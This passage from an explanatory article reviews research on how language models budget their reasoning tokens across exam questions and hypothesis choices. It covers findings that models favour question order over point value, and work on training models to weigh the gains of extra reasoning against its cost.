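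The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of tokens near the end. The correlation between a question's points and the tokens used on it was 0.00 for exams with 5 questions, 0.04 for 10 and 0.11 for 20. The correlation with a question's position was much stronger, at −0.48 for 20 questions, so later questions got fewer tokens. On average, DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on 4.5 questions in 10-question exams and 4.7 in 20-question exams.

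A test-taker with too little time for every question should tend to start with those worth the most points, though it needn't spend tokens in proportion to points, since an easy 15-point question may need very few. The models showed almost no tendency to start with these questions. When Fan and colleagues told them to plan their use of the budget, the models spread their effort more evenly but still didn't favour questions worth more points. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026), which gives models a contest with a shared budget and lets them skip problems, also reports that they struggle. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) tries to train this skill by teaching models to estimate how much work a problem will take, then rewarding them for solving or skipping problems under a strict limit.

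To respond to the stakes, a model has to estimate what more thinking would gain, then judge whether that gain justifies the extra thinking. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, tested these two abilities separately. A model saw a series of labels that mostly followed a simple rule. Considering more complicated rules could improve its predictions in the remaining rounds. A gain of 0.2 points a round would total at most 6 points with 30 rounds left, but only 1 point with 5 left.

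When language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were given only the labels, the price and the number of rounds left, their choice didn't change with the evidence, even when the exceptions had changed their predictions. When Li and colleagues also gave them the gain per round, their choice depended on that number but depended little on the price or the rounds left. Three models that were allowed to reason at length weighed the gain, the price and the rounds left correctly. When they weren't given the gain, only one of them finished its reasoning, and it couldn't estimate the gain from the labels.

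The researchers trained much smaller models from scratch on this task, and these models learned to make the decision well without being shown the right choices. Their reward was the accuracy of their predictions minus what they had paid, and the price and the number of rounds varied during training. De Sabbata and colleagues' reward could vary in the same way if each question came with a stated value and the reward multiplied the benefit of reasoning by that value.
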